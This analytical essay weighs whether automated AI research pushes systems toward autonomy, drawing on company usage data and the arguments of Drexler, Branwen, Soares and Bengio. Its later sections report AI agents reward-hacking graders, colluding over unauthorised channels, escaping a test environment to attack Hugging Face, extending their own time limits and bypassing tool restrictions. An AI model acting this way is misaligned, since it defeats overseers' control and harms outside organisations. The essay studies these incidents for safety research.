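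When 80% of the work in a 100-day project is automated, the project takes 20.8 days, 20 of them human work. An infinitely fast model would save only the other 0.8 days, whereas automating three-quarters of the remaining human work would save about 15 days. So as models get faster, developers gain more from automating the remaining human steps than from speeding up the automated ones.

The law assumes that human and machine steps happen one after another. In practice, a researcher can start several agents and check on each in turn, and so runs out of attention before running out of calendar time. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September account of how the company's researchers use coding agents, reports that by mid-August the research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays (eight hours of running time each) for every human workday. Before June, agents had run for fewer total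 hours than people worked. The median researcher now used more than $600 of model output a day at OpenAI's customer prices, and the heaviest tenth used more than $7,000.

OpenAI's 3.1 figure means 24.8 hours of agent running time per eight-hour human day, added up across agents and subagents that work in parallel, as Jungco (2026) explains in *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, misreads it as three days of research output for every human day. Six agent hours spent on a useless experiment add as much to the total as six spent on a good one. OpenAI also reports a record number of experiments per researcher in August, but its computing supply had grown too, so agents may explain only part of the increase.

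OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that median use in the research department, measured in output tokens, was 56 times higher in June 2026 than in November 2025. The increase was 27-fold in engineering and 13-fold in the legal department.

People remain closely involved in longer tasks. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them, excluding unclear cases. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but among successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI's November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), still describes the agents' performance as uneven.

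Researchers also delegate little high-level planning, which accounts for a minimal share of the agents' output tokens. Token counts probably understate this delegation, since a decision to drop a project takes one sentence while its code may take thousands of lines. Still, the low share fits OpenAI's description, in which people set research priorities, judge which ideas to pursue and decide whether to scale up a system.

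Google DeepMind's records show a similar division of labour. According to 虎嗅网, AI produced 91.3% of the company's code changes by September 2026, but only 11.9% of merge requests, which are proposals to add a batch of changes to the shared code, counted as fully autonomous. The rest needed people to set the direction, correct the model over several rounds or rewrite core parts. The boundary is somewhat arbitrary, since "fully autonomous" meant fewer than three rounds of human instruction, regardless of their length.

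Writing code now takes little time at both companies, but steering the agents still takes a lot. That gives developers a strong reason to automate the steering, though the gain may be smaller than Amdahl's law suggests at first sight, because other steps are slow too. 虎嗅网 points out that training a large model takes months and building new data centres takes years. Suppose 15 of the 20 days left in the earlier example are spent waiting for training runs. Automating all of the human work would then raise the speed-up from 4.8 to only 6.3.

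### General agents make hand-built stages less useful

Developers often add a stage to a pipeline to compensate for something the model does badly. They write a debugging routine because the model stops after an error, or a planning template because it leaves out baselines. When a better model arrives, the stage may add nothing, or it may prevent the model from taking a better approach. Developers also have to keep each stage's prompts and rules working with every new model and in every new field. With a general coding agent, they can replace the model and leave most of the scaffold unchanged.

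In Sakana's systems, better models have replaced the hand-built parts within the stages more readily than they have replaced the order of the stages. The first version of The AI Scientist needed a human-written program for each topic, the second wrote its own, and The Agentic Scientist leaves the work inside each stage to off-the-shelf coding agents. All three systems run their stages in a fixed order.

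Anthropic's researchers dropped their fixed workflow after it seemed to hold the agents back. ResearchArena's lightly guided agents wrote papers at about a hundredth of the FARS pipeline's running cost. General agents are plausibly cheaper to maintain too, but that claim rests on reasoning about software upkeep rather than published accounts.

Developers can also have reason to reduce autonomy, as Robin's did when they replaced an open-ended agent with a script. A general agent is worth its extra cost when the next step is hard to predict, but a script is more reliable if every project follows the same path.

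Rapid progress in models makes it harder to know which stages are worth keeping. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models are quickly getting better at the skills AI research requires, and that these skills are getting harder to measure. A team that spends six months tuning a pipeline for one model may find that the next model needs a different pipeline or none at all.

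### Training on long tasks

Reinforcement learning gives developers models that already tend to manage their own steps. On a long task, the reward often comes only at the end, so training strengthens whatever behaviors along the way made success more likely. These can include reading error messages, keeping notes, testing a small-scale version first and backtracking after a mistake.

A model that checks and corrects its own work is more likely to complete a long task. If a task has 20 steps and the model gets each one right 95% of the time, it completes the whole task without an error 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). If it notices and repairs half of its errors, each step effectively succeeds 97.5% of the time, and the whole task succeeds 60% of the time (0.975²⁰). Training that rewards only the final result therefore favours models that check and correct themselves, even if nobody sets out to teach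 them to. A rigid pipeline gives models little opportunity to do this.

*Aren't AIs just tools?*, part of the online companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book on the dangers of superhuman AI, goes further, arguing that training for effectiveness tends to make AI systems more driven and agent-like whether or not engineers want this, and that companies want it because their customers do. The book argues against building such systems, and the page's evidence consists of individual incidents, which cannot separate the effect of training from other changes between models.

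OpenAI's usage data do not isolate this effect either. The agents became more successful between January and July, but newer models may differ in their pretraining, reinforcement learning and surrounding software. The data do show that OpenAI does a lot of this kind of training. When the company shut down its container service, which provides the isolated environments where models run programs during training, the computing devoted to reinforcement learning fell sharply.

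A model trained with reinforcement learning still gets much of its knowledge from pretraining, in which it learns to predict existing text. Reinforcement learning makes an agent easier to choose, but developers can still use the same model to answer one narrow question inside a pipeline.

### Competition and public targets

In October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, set public deadlines of September 2026 for an intern-level research assistant and March 2028 for a more capable automated AI researcher. On September 6, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had met the first deadline "according to our measurements". It defines a research intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The usage data are consistent with this claim, but OpenAI both defined the goal and judged whether it had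 been met.

The second target requires a different kind of autonomy. OpenAI describes the automated researcher as a system that advances deep learning and AI safety under human supervision. Kahn takes this to mean the system would choose its own research questions and need less human input in its experiments. People still usually choose the question, so a developer with a March 2028 deadline has a reason to start letting systems choose it well before then.

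Other companies have set targets for the use of agents. TechSpot's *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code* reports that Meta wanted agents to assist with 55% of code changes in certain groups by the end of 2025. A target like this gives engineers a reason to delegate work whether or not the work improves. At Google, the share of new code that AI generates rose from 25% in October 2024 to 75% in 2026, and people review that code. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* adds that chief executive Sundar Pichai announced a shift to "agentic workflows" with increasing autonomy. Engineers and agents together completed one complex code migration in a sixth of the time such work took a year earlier.

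Claims of success add to the pressure. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that Koray Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement a major factor behind the lab's growing capabilities. Here the term means that AI helps scientists design, train and debug the next models, not that a system rebuilds itself. This is compatible with people steering 88% of the code changes. Rivals who read that AI has shortened Google's release cycle have a reason to delegate more of their own research to AI, even if nobody can say how much of the gain came from delegation.

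Outsiders have little chance of finding out how much AI speeds up research inside a developer. When METR, an independent evaluator, examined this at Anthropic, it had to let the company redact non-public information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. It evidently regards its methods of accelerating research as a competitive advantage.

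### Branwen's argument that tools become agents

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, predicted this drift toward autonomy years before the current systems existed. Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* responds to the idea, developed by Holden Karnofsky, that advanced AI could remain a tool. In Karnofsky's scheme, a tool and an agent both calculate which action would best achieve an aim. The tool then shows its findings to a person, as Google Maps does with routes, while the agent carries out the action.

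Branwen's economic argument applies Amdahl's law to the people who approve each action. If a person accounts for half the delay in a trading program's decisions, the program can never become more than twice as fast while that person still has to approve them. The person's contribution to quality can also shrink. In advanced chess, where people play with computer help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, people mostly picked among the program's suggestions. From about 2007, by Branwen's account, human mistakes, including slips of the mouse, increasingly decided who won.

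Branwen also argues that the freedom to act makes a system better at finding answers, because it can choose which data to collect and how to use its computing. Suppose a researcher wants to find, to within one degree, where a material changes phase between 0 and 100 degrees. A plan fixed in advance needs about 99 measurements, one at each degree. A researcher who measures at 50, then at 25 or 75 depending on the result, and keeps halving the range needs only seven.

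Branwen also argues that an agent can always do at least as well as a tool, since it can choose not to act when acting doesn't help. This holds only if the agent has learned to recognise those cases. Branwen acknowledges that regulation or fear of rare disasters may slow the adoption of agents, but expects people to prefer them "unless they're considerably worse".

### Drexler's bounded services

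Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) argues that research can be automated as a collection of bounded services, each performing a defined task. The slides for his 2019 talk, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, describe research and development as "a bunch of tasks to automate". One service might propose a new training method, another implement it and a third test it. Better methods then produce better services, so AI technology can improve itself without any single system improving itself.

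Drexler expects this arrangement to win for practical reasons. Engineers can test each component separately, replace a weak one and have competing systems check one another's work. Optimising a component for its task also narrows its behaviour, because time spent on anything else makes it less efficient. A general agent running the whole process would need the same abilities, so combining them in one system hides the complexity and makes it harder to control.

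Drexler also answers the argument from speed by separating three human roles. Participation means doing a step inside the research loop, and it can delay everything that follows. Guidance means setting objectives and assessing results. Monitoring means watching for danger and intervening if necessary. The loop does not have to stop for guidance or monitoring. For example, a manager can read the results in the evening and change next week's priorities while the experiments continue. Only participation therefore belongs in the slow part of Amdahl's law, 1 − p.

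Drexler sees little reason to hand over control of strategic decisions. A choice between research programmes can usually wait a day, unlike trading or missile defence, where a system may need to respond faster than a person can. A system that can make an excellent decision can also present a person with excellent options. Senior people are therefore likely to keep their authority.

In the services model, Drexler counts agents with bounded tasks as one kind of service. He acknowledges that such capable services would make it easy to build a dangerous general agent, and he thinks somebody probably will unless others actively prevent it.

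### How both arguments have fared

The evidence so far supports Drexler's view of how research questions are chosen. He predicted that human work would shift from technical implementation to describing tasks and evaluating performance, which is close to what OpenAI and Google DeepMind now report. Leaders at both companies mostly don't let agents set more of the research agenda, although they could do so today.

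Within a task, Branwen's prediction looks better. Researchers increasingly let agents decide what to try next, and the CORAL agent, which did so, typically needed a fraction of the scored attempts that fixed search loops used. Adaptive choice doesn't always require an open-ended agent, though. A ten-line script can use results to halve a temperature range, and AlphaEvolve adapts its search to earlier scores while its designers control every step of the loop. Branwen's argument therefore supports responding to evidence more strongly than it supports letting one system decide everything.

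*Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, a reassessment posted on the Effective Altruism Forum more than four years after Drexler's report, argues that he neglected foundation models, which learn from broad data and can then do many jobs. After reading the report, its author had imagined a separate model trained from scratch for each task in the economy. In Co-Scientist, by contrast, six specialised agents are all the same Gemini model with different instructions. Developers can still limit what each agent does, and Drexler himself argued that a narrow task does not require narrow knowledge. But developers have to set those limits through instructions, permissions and budgets, because the model is capable of far more than its assigned role.

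The idea of many cooperating systems has survived the move toward more autonomy. *Artificial symbiotic intelligence* (Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika, 2026) suggests that general AI may arrive as societies of agents whose collective abilities exceed those of any single model. Anthropic's automated researchers and the agents that formalised Fermat's Last Theorem already work in groups. The agents in these groups choose many of their own steps, so the groups combine Drexler's division of labour with the autonomy of Branwen's agents.

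The intervention data count against Drexler's hope that people could quickly step back to guidance and monitoring. More than half of successful half-day tasks need someone to step in, so people are still in the loop and developers still face pressure to remove them. Agents at OpenAI have also escaped a test environment and attacked another company, although Drexler had expected that basic AI research need not affect the outside world directly.

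Branwen's condition may explain why developers haven't gone further. The shadow evaluation and Owen and Bye's test suggest that an agent left to plan its own research is still considerably worse than a good scientist. A company that removed its researchers from this work today would save their time but probably lose most of the results.

### Checking, liability, pauses and control

The time it takes to check results limits how much autonomy is worth having. Suppose a project used to take 100 hours, including 10 hours of checking, and an agent now does the other 90 hours of work 100 times as fast. If checking still takes 10 hours, the project takes 10.9 hours, which is 9.2 times faster. But a person who didn't do the work may need to reconstruct what happened. If that raises the checking time to 30 hours, the project is only 3.2 times faster.

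The agent's own report is a poor substitute for checking its work. Owen and Bye's answer to whether AI can automate AI research yet is "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise". 虎嗅网 adds that where research has no clear test of success, letting AI grade itself on a proxy measure encourages reward hacking and can erode its real ability. This problem is largely absent in mathematics, where proof checkers can verify results.

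Liability is another reason to keep a person in charge, since somebody has to answer for harm. Drexler observes that in biomedical research, law, regulation and institutional rules often require human oversight of clinical work and experiments on living subjects. An agent that trains small models overnight faces few such rules. Financial risk alone may not be enough to keep people involved. Branwen cites the trading firm Knight Capital, whose automated system lost heavily before staff could intervene, and attributes this to competition that leaves little room for human supervision. There is little direct evidence of how much liability slows the automation of research.

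Safety pauses can slow work on the restricted models while researchers shift most of the freed computing to other models. In July 2026, after agents compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. On August 7 it restricted its Astra models to more secure environments because of their possible hacking abilities. Over the following week, the computing allocated to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the loss. These figures imply that total computing in the workloads OpenAI examined fell by only about 2%.

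Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed limiting delegation more directly. According to 虎嗅网, he wants the US Congress to require a cooling-off period of 60 to 90 days after a company trains a breakthrough model, during which the company could not use the model to develop its successor.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, feels pressure both to slow down and to speed up. Kahn reports that he expects "general AI progress to increasingly be bottlenecked by confidence in monitoring" and hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until companies share safety standards. Pachocki also thinks the strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly is the need to build defences against dangerous AI. If rivals' models are a threat, that argument gives each company a safety reason to keep training smarter models.

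Many scientists also want to steer the agents, and not only because they distrust them. Drexler sees human oversight as valuable in design work because finding out what people want is part of the job. A researcher may also see an early result and realise that a different question is more interesting. Co-Scientist allows researchers to change direction during a run. With Kosmos, a scientist who spots a false assumption in the first hour has to start again or wait for a report that relies on that assumption.

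## Whether hard research produces goal-directed, resource-seeking systems

Some AI safety researchers think that the drift toward autonomy carries a risk developers can't engineer away, because any system able to finish hard, long projects will also behave as though it has goals. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made this case in a short blog post, *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (Soares, 2023). If he is right, fixed stages can prevent a research system from behaving this way only by limiting its ability to do such projects.

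### From long tasks to wanting

Soares begins with the observation that long tasks in the real world bring unforeseen obstacles, such as a broken machine or a mislabelled dataset. To finish the task, a system has to work out what went wrong, find a way past it and return to its original target. If it switched targets at each obstacle, it would not reliably reach any of them. A system that succeeds at this therefore brings about the same outcome from many starting points and despite many kinds of obstacle, which is how Soares defines wanting "in the behaviorist sense". Under this definition, the ability to finish long tasks is nearly the same property as the tendency to want things. He argued that models in 2023 lacked both.

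The definition leaves out feelings and inner mechanisms. In an example Soares borrows from Eliezer Yudkowsky, nobody thinks a blender wants to blend apples, but we might start to say it does if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry and loaded itself with apples. Wanting in this sense also comes in degrees. A chess program has a little of it, because it steers the board toward checkmate whatever its opponent plays.

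The argument applies well to research. In a comment quoted in the discussion under the post, Soares imagines replacing an experimental biologist with a plan written in advance. The plan would need a branch for every possible result. If each experiment has three possible outcomes, a plan for 20 successive experiments has 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, paths. Nobody could write that down, so something has to choose each experiment in light of the earlier results and the project's purpose.

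Soares also claims, with what he admits is even less argument, that the system's target need not be the one its developers trained it to pursue. Evolution favoured humans who left many descendants, but humans acquired a taste for good meals and admiring friends, and later invented birth control. Training on research tasks might likewise produce a system that pursues something merely associated with success during training, such as a high score.

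### The further step to resources

The definition doesn't mention resources, so the claim that such systems would seek them depends on instrumental convergence, the idea that very different goals call for the same means. Computing time, money, access to other machines and continuing to run would help with almost any project. Soares worries that a system skilled at removing obstacles will treat a person who tries to shut it down as another obstacle.

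A simple calculation shows why longer tasks make this more of a concern. Suppose an agent can spend c hours obtaining extra computing power that will then make it k times as fast. A task that would have taken T hours now takes c + T/k, so the detour saves time whenever

T > ck / (k − 1).

If the detour takes one hour and doubles the agent's speed, it saves time only on tasks that would otherwise take more than two hours. A 90-minute task would take longer with the detour, but a 100-hour project would finish in 51 hours.

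The calculation shows only that the resources would be useful. An agent will pursue them only if it considers doing so, has a way to get them, and gives its target more weight than the limits people have set. Soares's argument about obstacles does not establish any of these conditions.

### A model that only answers questions

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop the training of language models from human feedback, objected in the same discussion that a system may be very good at working out which action would best achieve X without wanting X. If asked about Y, it may apply the same skill to Y. Another participant pointed out that people can ask again whenever something new happens, so nobody needs to write the impossible plan in advance.

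A laboratory searching for a stronger alloy might ask a model each morning which experiment to run next. If the furnace fails, the model suggests a test that doesn't need one. If the laboratory later decides that it cares more about conductivity and changes a word in the prompt, the model helps with that instead. The project continues despite an obstacle, but the model shows no attachment to either target.

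Christiano's main objection to Soares's post is that "want" changes meaning partway through the argument. In the weak sense, a system wants X if it proposes good, adaptable strategies when someone asks it for X, and people can change what it wants by changing the prompt. Arguments about AI risk depend on a stronger sense, in which people can't control or properly test what the system wants and it may undermine their safety measures. Success at long tasks is evidence of wanting in the weak sense. Showing that a system wants things in the strong sense takes a separate argument, which Soares only sketches.

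Another participant reversed the chess example, pointing out that a program that plans brilliantly on the board does nothing when someone swaps the pieces or refuses to make its moves. Goal-directedness therefore has a scope. A coding agent might be extremely persistent about getting a program to run but have no tendency to affect anything outside its project folder.

Another commenter tried to formalize the argument. If a system achieves X with probability p, the obstacles that defeat it can have a total probability of at most 1 − p. This is true of any system, including a thermostat, and doesn't show what the system would do if somebody cancelled X. The commenter concluded that a trivial premise has only trivial consequences and that an argument for danger needs further assumptions. Another reader, in a later review on the same page, largely agreed and listed three ways the danger might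 not follow. The system might also have the goal of acting with integrity, and that goal might be strong enough to override its other one. Its pursuit of goals might not carry over to new situations in which turning against people would benefit it. Or people might choose not to build systems that pursue long-term goals on their own.

The disagreement has been hard to settle by observing models' behavior. One participant predicted that AI would manage long tasks, such as writing novels, without becoming goal-directed across situations. Another replied that the dispute was almost entirely about what "tool-like" means and that nobody knew how to measure it. Agents have since worked for days on open mathematical problems, which shows that they can do long tasks but not whether they are goal-directed beyond those tasks.

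### What the scaffold adds

Christiano's reply concerns the model, but a research project involves a whole system. In the alloy example, the laboratory supplies the persistence. Suppose a scaffold replaces the laboratory. It stores the goal, prompts the model for the next step, carries out that step, and repeats until the goal is met. The model hasn't changed, but the combined system now reaches its target despite obstacles, so it wants something by Soares's definition. A participant in the discussion made this point by asking where to draw the system's boundary. The model and scaffold together may have a goal that matters, even if nothing worrying may be visible in the model alone.

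A goal stored in a scaffold is still easier to manage than one trained into a model, because people can read, edit or delete it. Christiano's point about control holds if the system cannot alter the stored goal and the model follows it. The model may not follow it, because training on long tasks rewards models that recover from setbacks, and an agent trained this way may keep working when its instructions tell it to stop.

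A staged pipeline can therefore be goal-directed even though its steps run in a fixed order. AlphaEvolve can start from a poor program and keep raising the program's score through thousands of failed variations. It is strongly directed at that score, although it can only propose changes to a program. A pipeline with no rule for a particular failure cannot work around it, which makes the pipeline both less goal-directed and less useful, much as Soares would predict.

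The range of actions a system can take matters more than the order of its stages. A coding agent placed inside a stage is still persistent, and it can work on anything that stage lets it touch. Drexler's bounded services depend on limiting that access. Stages provide points where a person or a program can compare the work with the instructions and halt the run, but only if the agent cannot change the check. An open-ended agent can work under the same permissions and spending limits, so a pipeline's sequence of steps is not a safeguard in itself.

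### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning at the University of Montreal, would rather build systems without goals than try to contain systems that have them. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio and colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts but does not act. One part of it generates theories that could account for the available data. Another answers questions by averaging over those theories, giving more weight to the more probable ones:

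P(answer | question, data) = Σ P(theory | data) × P(answer | question, theory).

Suppose an alloy keeps cracking, and the data give a 60% probability that impurities are the cause and a 40% probability that overheating is. Purifying the metal would stop the cracks with probability 0.9 if impurities are the cause and 0.2 if overheating is. The system should put the overall probability that purifying works at 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62. A system that adopted the leading theory would put it at 0.9. Keeping both theories also shows researchers that purifying the metal is an informative experiment, because the two theories predict such different results.

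Bengio and colleagues see two main uses for such a system. It could help scientists with research, or it could act as a guardrail for an AI agent. As a guardrail, it would estimate the probability that a proposed action would cause harm and block the action if that probability is too high.

The main objection to the Scientist AI is that somebody can easily turn it into an agent. A short script could query it for the experiment most likely to produce a stronger alloy, run that experiment, add the result to the data and repeat. The Scientist AI would only make predictions, but the whole system would pursue a goal, and companies have a reason to build it because removing people from the loop saves time. A commenter on Soares's post raised a deeper worry about any question-answering system that can do novel science. To design a working fusion power plant, such a system would have to anticipate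 obstacles and revise its plans internally, which may involve much the same reasoning that an agent does. Another commenter thought this unlikely to produce hidden goals, because a system trained only to predict existing data has no way to change those data.

The objection about scripts is weaker against the guardrail, which is useful even if companies insist on building agents. But the guardrail needs accurate estimates of how likely unfamiliar actions are to cause harm, and small risks add up. If it allows every action with less than a 1% chance of harm, an agent could take 10,000 actions that each have a 0.1% chance, and we would expect about ten of them to cause harm.

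### Scores, obstacles and resources

Incidents with real systems suggest which worries are realistic, but people often call any unauthorised action power-seeking, so three kinds of behaviour need separating.

| Behaviour | Example | What should end it |
|---|---|---|
| Pursuing a score | Reporting only the luckiest of many random seeds | A score that no longer rewards the trick |
| Working around an obstacle | Lengthening a time limit so that an experiment can finish | Removing the obstacle, or finishing the task |
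| Seeking resources | Collecting passwords that have no use in the present task | Possibly nothing in the task, because the resources could serve many later aims |

One action can belong to more than one row. An agent that extends its own time limit has obtained more computing time, but if it uses that time only to finish the assigned experiment, the action is weak evidence that it seeks resources in general.

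The earliest of the four incidents involved a staged system, version 1 of The AI Scientist. In their original 2024 preprint, Lu and colleagues reported that when experiments ran too long, the system sometimes tried to extend the time limit instead of making its code faster. In another run, its code kept launching new copies of itself until a person intervened. In a third, it saved its progress so often that the files took up nearly a terabyte of storage.

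Each run used or tried to use more resources than its designers had intended, but none looks much like resource-seeking. The time limit kept the coding assistant from finishing the experiment, so changing it was a workaround. The endless copies and oversized files could have been ordinary programming mistakes. Lu and colleagues describe no attempt to save the extra capacity for another purpose. The fixed stages did not prevent any of this, because the assistant was free to write code that caused it within the experiment stage.

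Anthropic's automated alignment researchers were open-ended agents that mainly pursued a score. Besides the shortcuts described earlier, Wen and colleagues caught agents recovering some of the hidden test labels from the scoring service. On the coding task, agents ran the programs they were supposed to judge and so got the answers without using the weak teacher or the strong model. Nobody on the team had predicted these hacks, and agents found new ones after the team patched the environment. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was extremely tight, at around ten over hundreds of hours. The hacks would have raised the score on the current task but gave the agents nothing they could use afterwards.

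Even here the motive is uncertain. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) give the example of a game-playing agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin. Similarly, a model that cares about its grader's judgement and one that cares about the intended goal behave identically whenever the grader rewards the right thing (Apollo Research's summary of the study, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, 2026). To distinguish them, the researchers train models on invented documents that change their beliefs about what the grader rewards. If a model's behaviour follows the new belief, that is evidence that it is trying to please the grader.

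The distinction matters because similar motives carry different risks. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* distinguishes a model that wants a high reward on its current task from one that wants to be deployed, regardless of its reward. The first might cheat on a test and then stop, but the second would have a reason to influence decisions about its own future, which is much closer to the danger Soares has in mind.

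### OpenAI's July 2026 incident

The most serious of the four incidents began with cybersecurity tests in which OpenAI assigned agents to exploit flaws in particular pieces of software. The agents had weaker safeguards than OpenAI's public products. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents communicated through unauthorised channels, reached the internet and compromised both OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An internal research model was responsible for most of the activity.

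OpenAI let outside investigators examine the records. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents meant to work in isolation had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. Around 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

Many of the agents had been given impossible tasks. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on their message board. The agents soon found a way to produce the answers without doing the work, but they wrongly believed that the scoring program would also check their method, so they spent days looking for ways to deceive it. This did not improve their scores, because OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check.

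Wijk and colleagues used an AI model to label the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. An agent could have more than one motive.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
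| Helping other agents | 21 |

The investigators did not have time to check these labels in detail, so the exact numbers are unreliable, but the broad pattern is informative. Two-thirds of the agents showed an interest in infrastructure or credentials. But when the AI model assigned each agent a single main motive, about 60% were trying to understand the scorer and 30% were looking for solutions or earlier attempts. At most about a tenth had any other main motive. So for most of the agents, resources seem to have been a means to a score.

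OpenAI reports that some agents stopped reasoning about their own tasks and began gathering access, credentials and information that might be useful to the group. This is the clearest case of resource-seeking in the four incidents, because the agents gathered these resources without a specific use for them. One agent wrote in its reasoning that it had "diverged" from the original task.

The evidence gives Soares's argument mixed support. The agents were extraordinarily persistent, and they pursued a passing score after recognising that the people who set the task wanted something else. That fits his claim that a trained system may pursue a target that is only close to the intended one. OpenAI also found that training had reinforced attempts to probe the limits of the environment, which became more common during one of the training runs behind the internal model. But a system bent on preserving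 itself and its original goal would not have behaved as some of the agents did. Some changed their targets when other agents asked them to, and several volunteered for experiments that were likely to end their own runs, usually because they had little budget left or thought their own tasks were already lost.

A few of the agents read the message board, judged the activity unethical and left. Others objected to particular tactics, such as using compromised infrastructure to email a dataset's owner and ask for access. The agents showed this restraint only sometimes, but it is an example of the competing motives that the reviewer of Soares's post hoped for. OpenAI is now expanding training that rewards agents for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping. Agents don't need to persist at impossible tasks in order to complete long ones, so this kind of persistence may be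 easier to reduce than Soares's argument suggests.

Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate the incident, writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026) that she had expected to find agents stealing answers. Having seen the scale of their cooperation, she thinks another jump of this size could motivate agents to maintain a hidden presence inside an AI company. A commenter on her post offers a simpler reading: the system was trying very hard to complete its task and found that communication and concealment helped. The evidence on motives favours the commenter's account of July, but it is less reassuring about later models, because a group of agents that gathers access to get a better score can still do a great deal of damage with it.

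### Anthropic's October 2026 report

The fourth set of incidents comes from Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). In these cases, Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, accessed data that required payment or permission, or bypassed the limits of its web-reading tool. Anthropic considers them far less severe than earlier cybersecurity incidents and found minimal real-world effects.

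In most of these cases, the agent was working around a restriction to get a particular page or piece of data. The form submission is harder to classify. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) explains that Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was part of an appeal for information about unsolved murders in Philadelphia, and the model submitted a false tip. No obstacle blocked it, and the tip brought it no resources. It apparently carried out the task without recognising that the page was real and that a tip would have real consequences.

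Only two of the four cases involved systems built to do research. The OpenAI agents were taking a cybersecurity test, and Anthropic's report covers various evaluations and internal uses. Those two cases are relevant to research agents, which use the same kinds of models and tools, but a laboratory that gives an agent a dataset and no internet access faces different risks.

### Why the incidents give no rates by design

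Comparing the safety of staged systems and freer agents requires a count of opportunities for incidents as well as a count of incidents, and the choice of what to count as an opportunity can greatly change the result. The counts of one incident for staged systems and three for freer agents therefore do not establish that stages are safer.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a scan of about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which Claude might have had internet access. The scan found three cases of unauthorised access to real systems. After discovering a fourth in transcripts the scan had missed, the company searched roughly 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no others as serious. The rate was one case per 47,000 transcripts in the first scan and, counting all four cases, about one per 120 million in the larger search.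 The second rate is lower mainly because most of the added transcripts came from other kinds of work. Neither rate distinguishes staged pipelines from open-ended agents.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, or 21%. With so few runs, the true rate in that setting could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 35%. The UK AI Security Institute had deliberately allowed internet access, and the model's usual cyber safeguards were off. No staged system attempted the same challenge, so there is no equivalent rate to compare with the 21%.

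Detection also varies. An OpenAI team noticed some of the agents' unauthorised messages and internet access in late May, but the people who handled the security problems in early July did not know how much the agents were communicating. A small research group running a pipeline overnight may never read its logs. Safeguards also affect the number of incidents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that blocks an attempted escape from a test environment before the action runs, which should make completed escapes rarer even if models try just as often.

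OpenAI ran the closest thing to a controlled comparison, a test of how often a model compromises infrastructure during these cybersecurity tasks. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual scaffold (the software around the model) and system prompt (its standing instructions). But OpenAI changed both together, and neither setup was a staged research pipeline.

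A matched experiment like the one outlined earlier could measure unauthorised actions as well as research quality. Every group would need the same permissions, and some tasks should be impossible. The researchers would record both blocked and successful attempts and report them per run and per hour. Suppose a pipeline makes two unauthorised attempts in 1,000 one-hour runs, and an open-ended agent makes ten in 1,000 ten-hour runs. The agent's rate is five times as high per run but half as high per hour.
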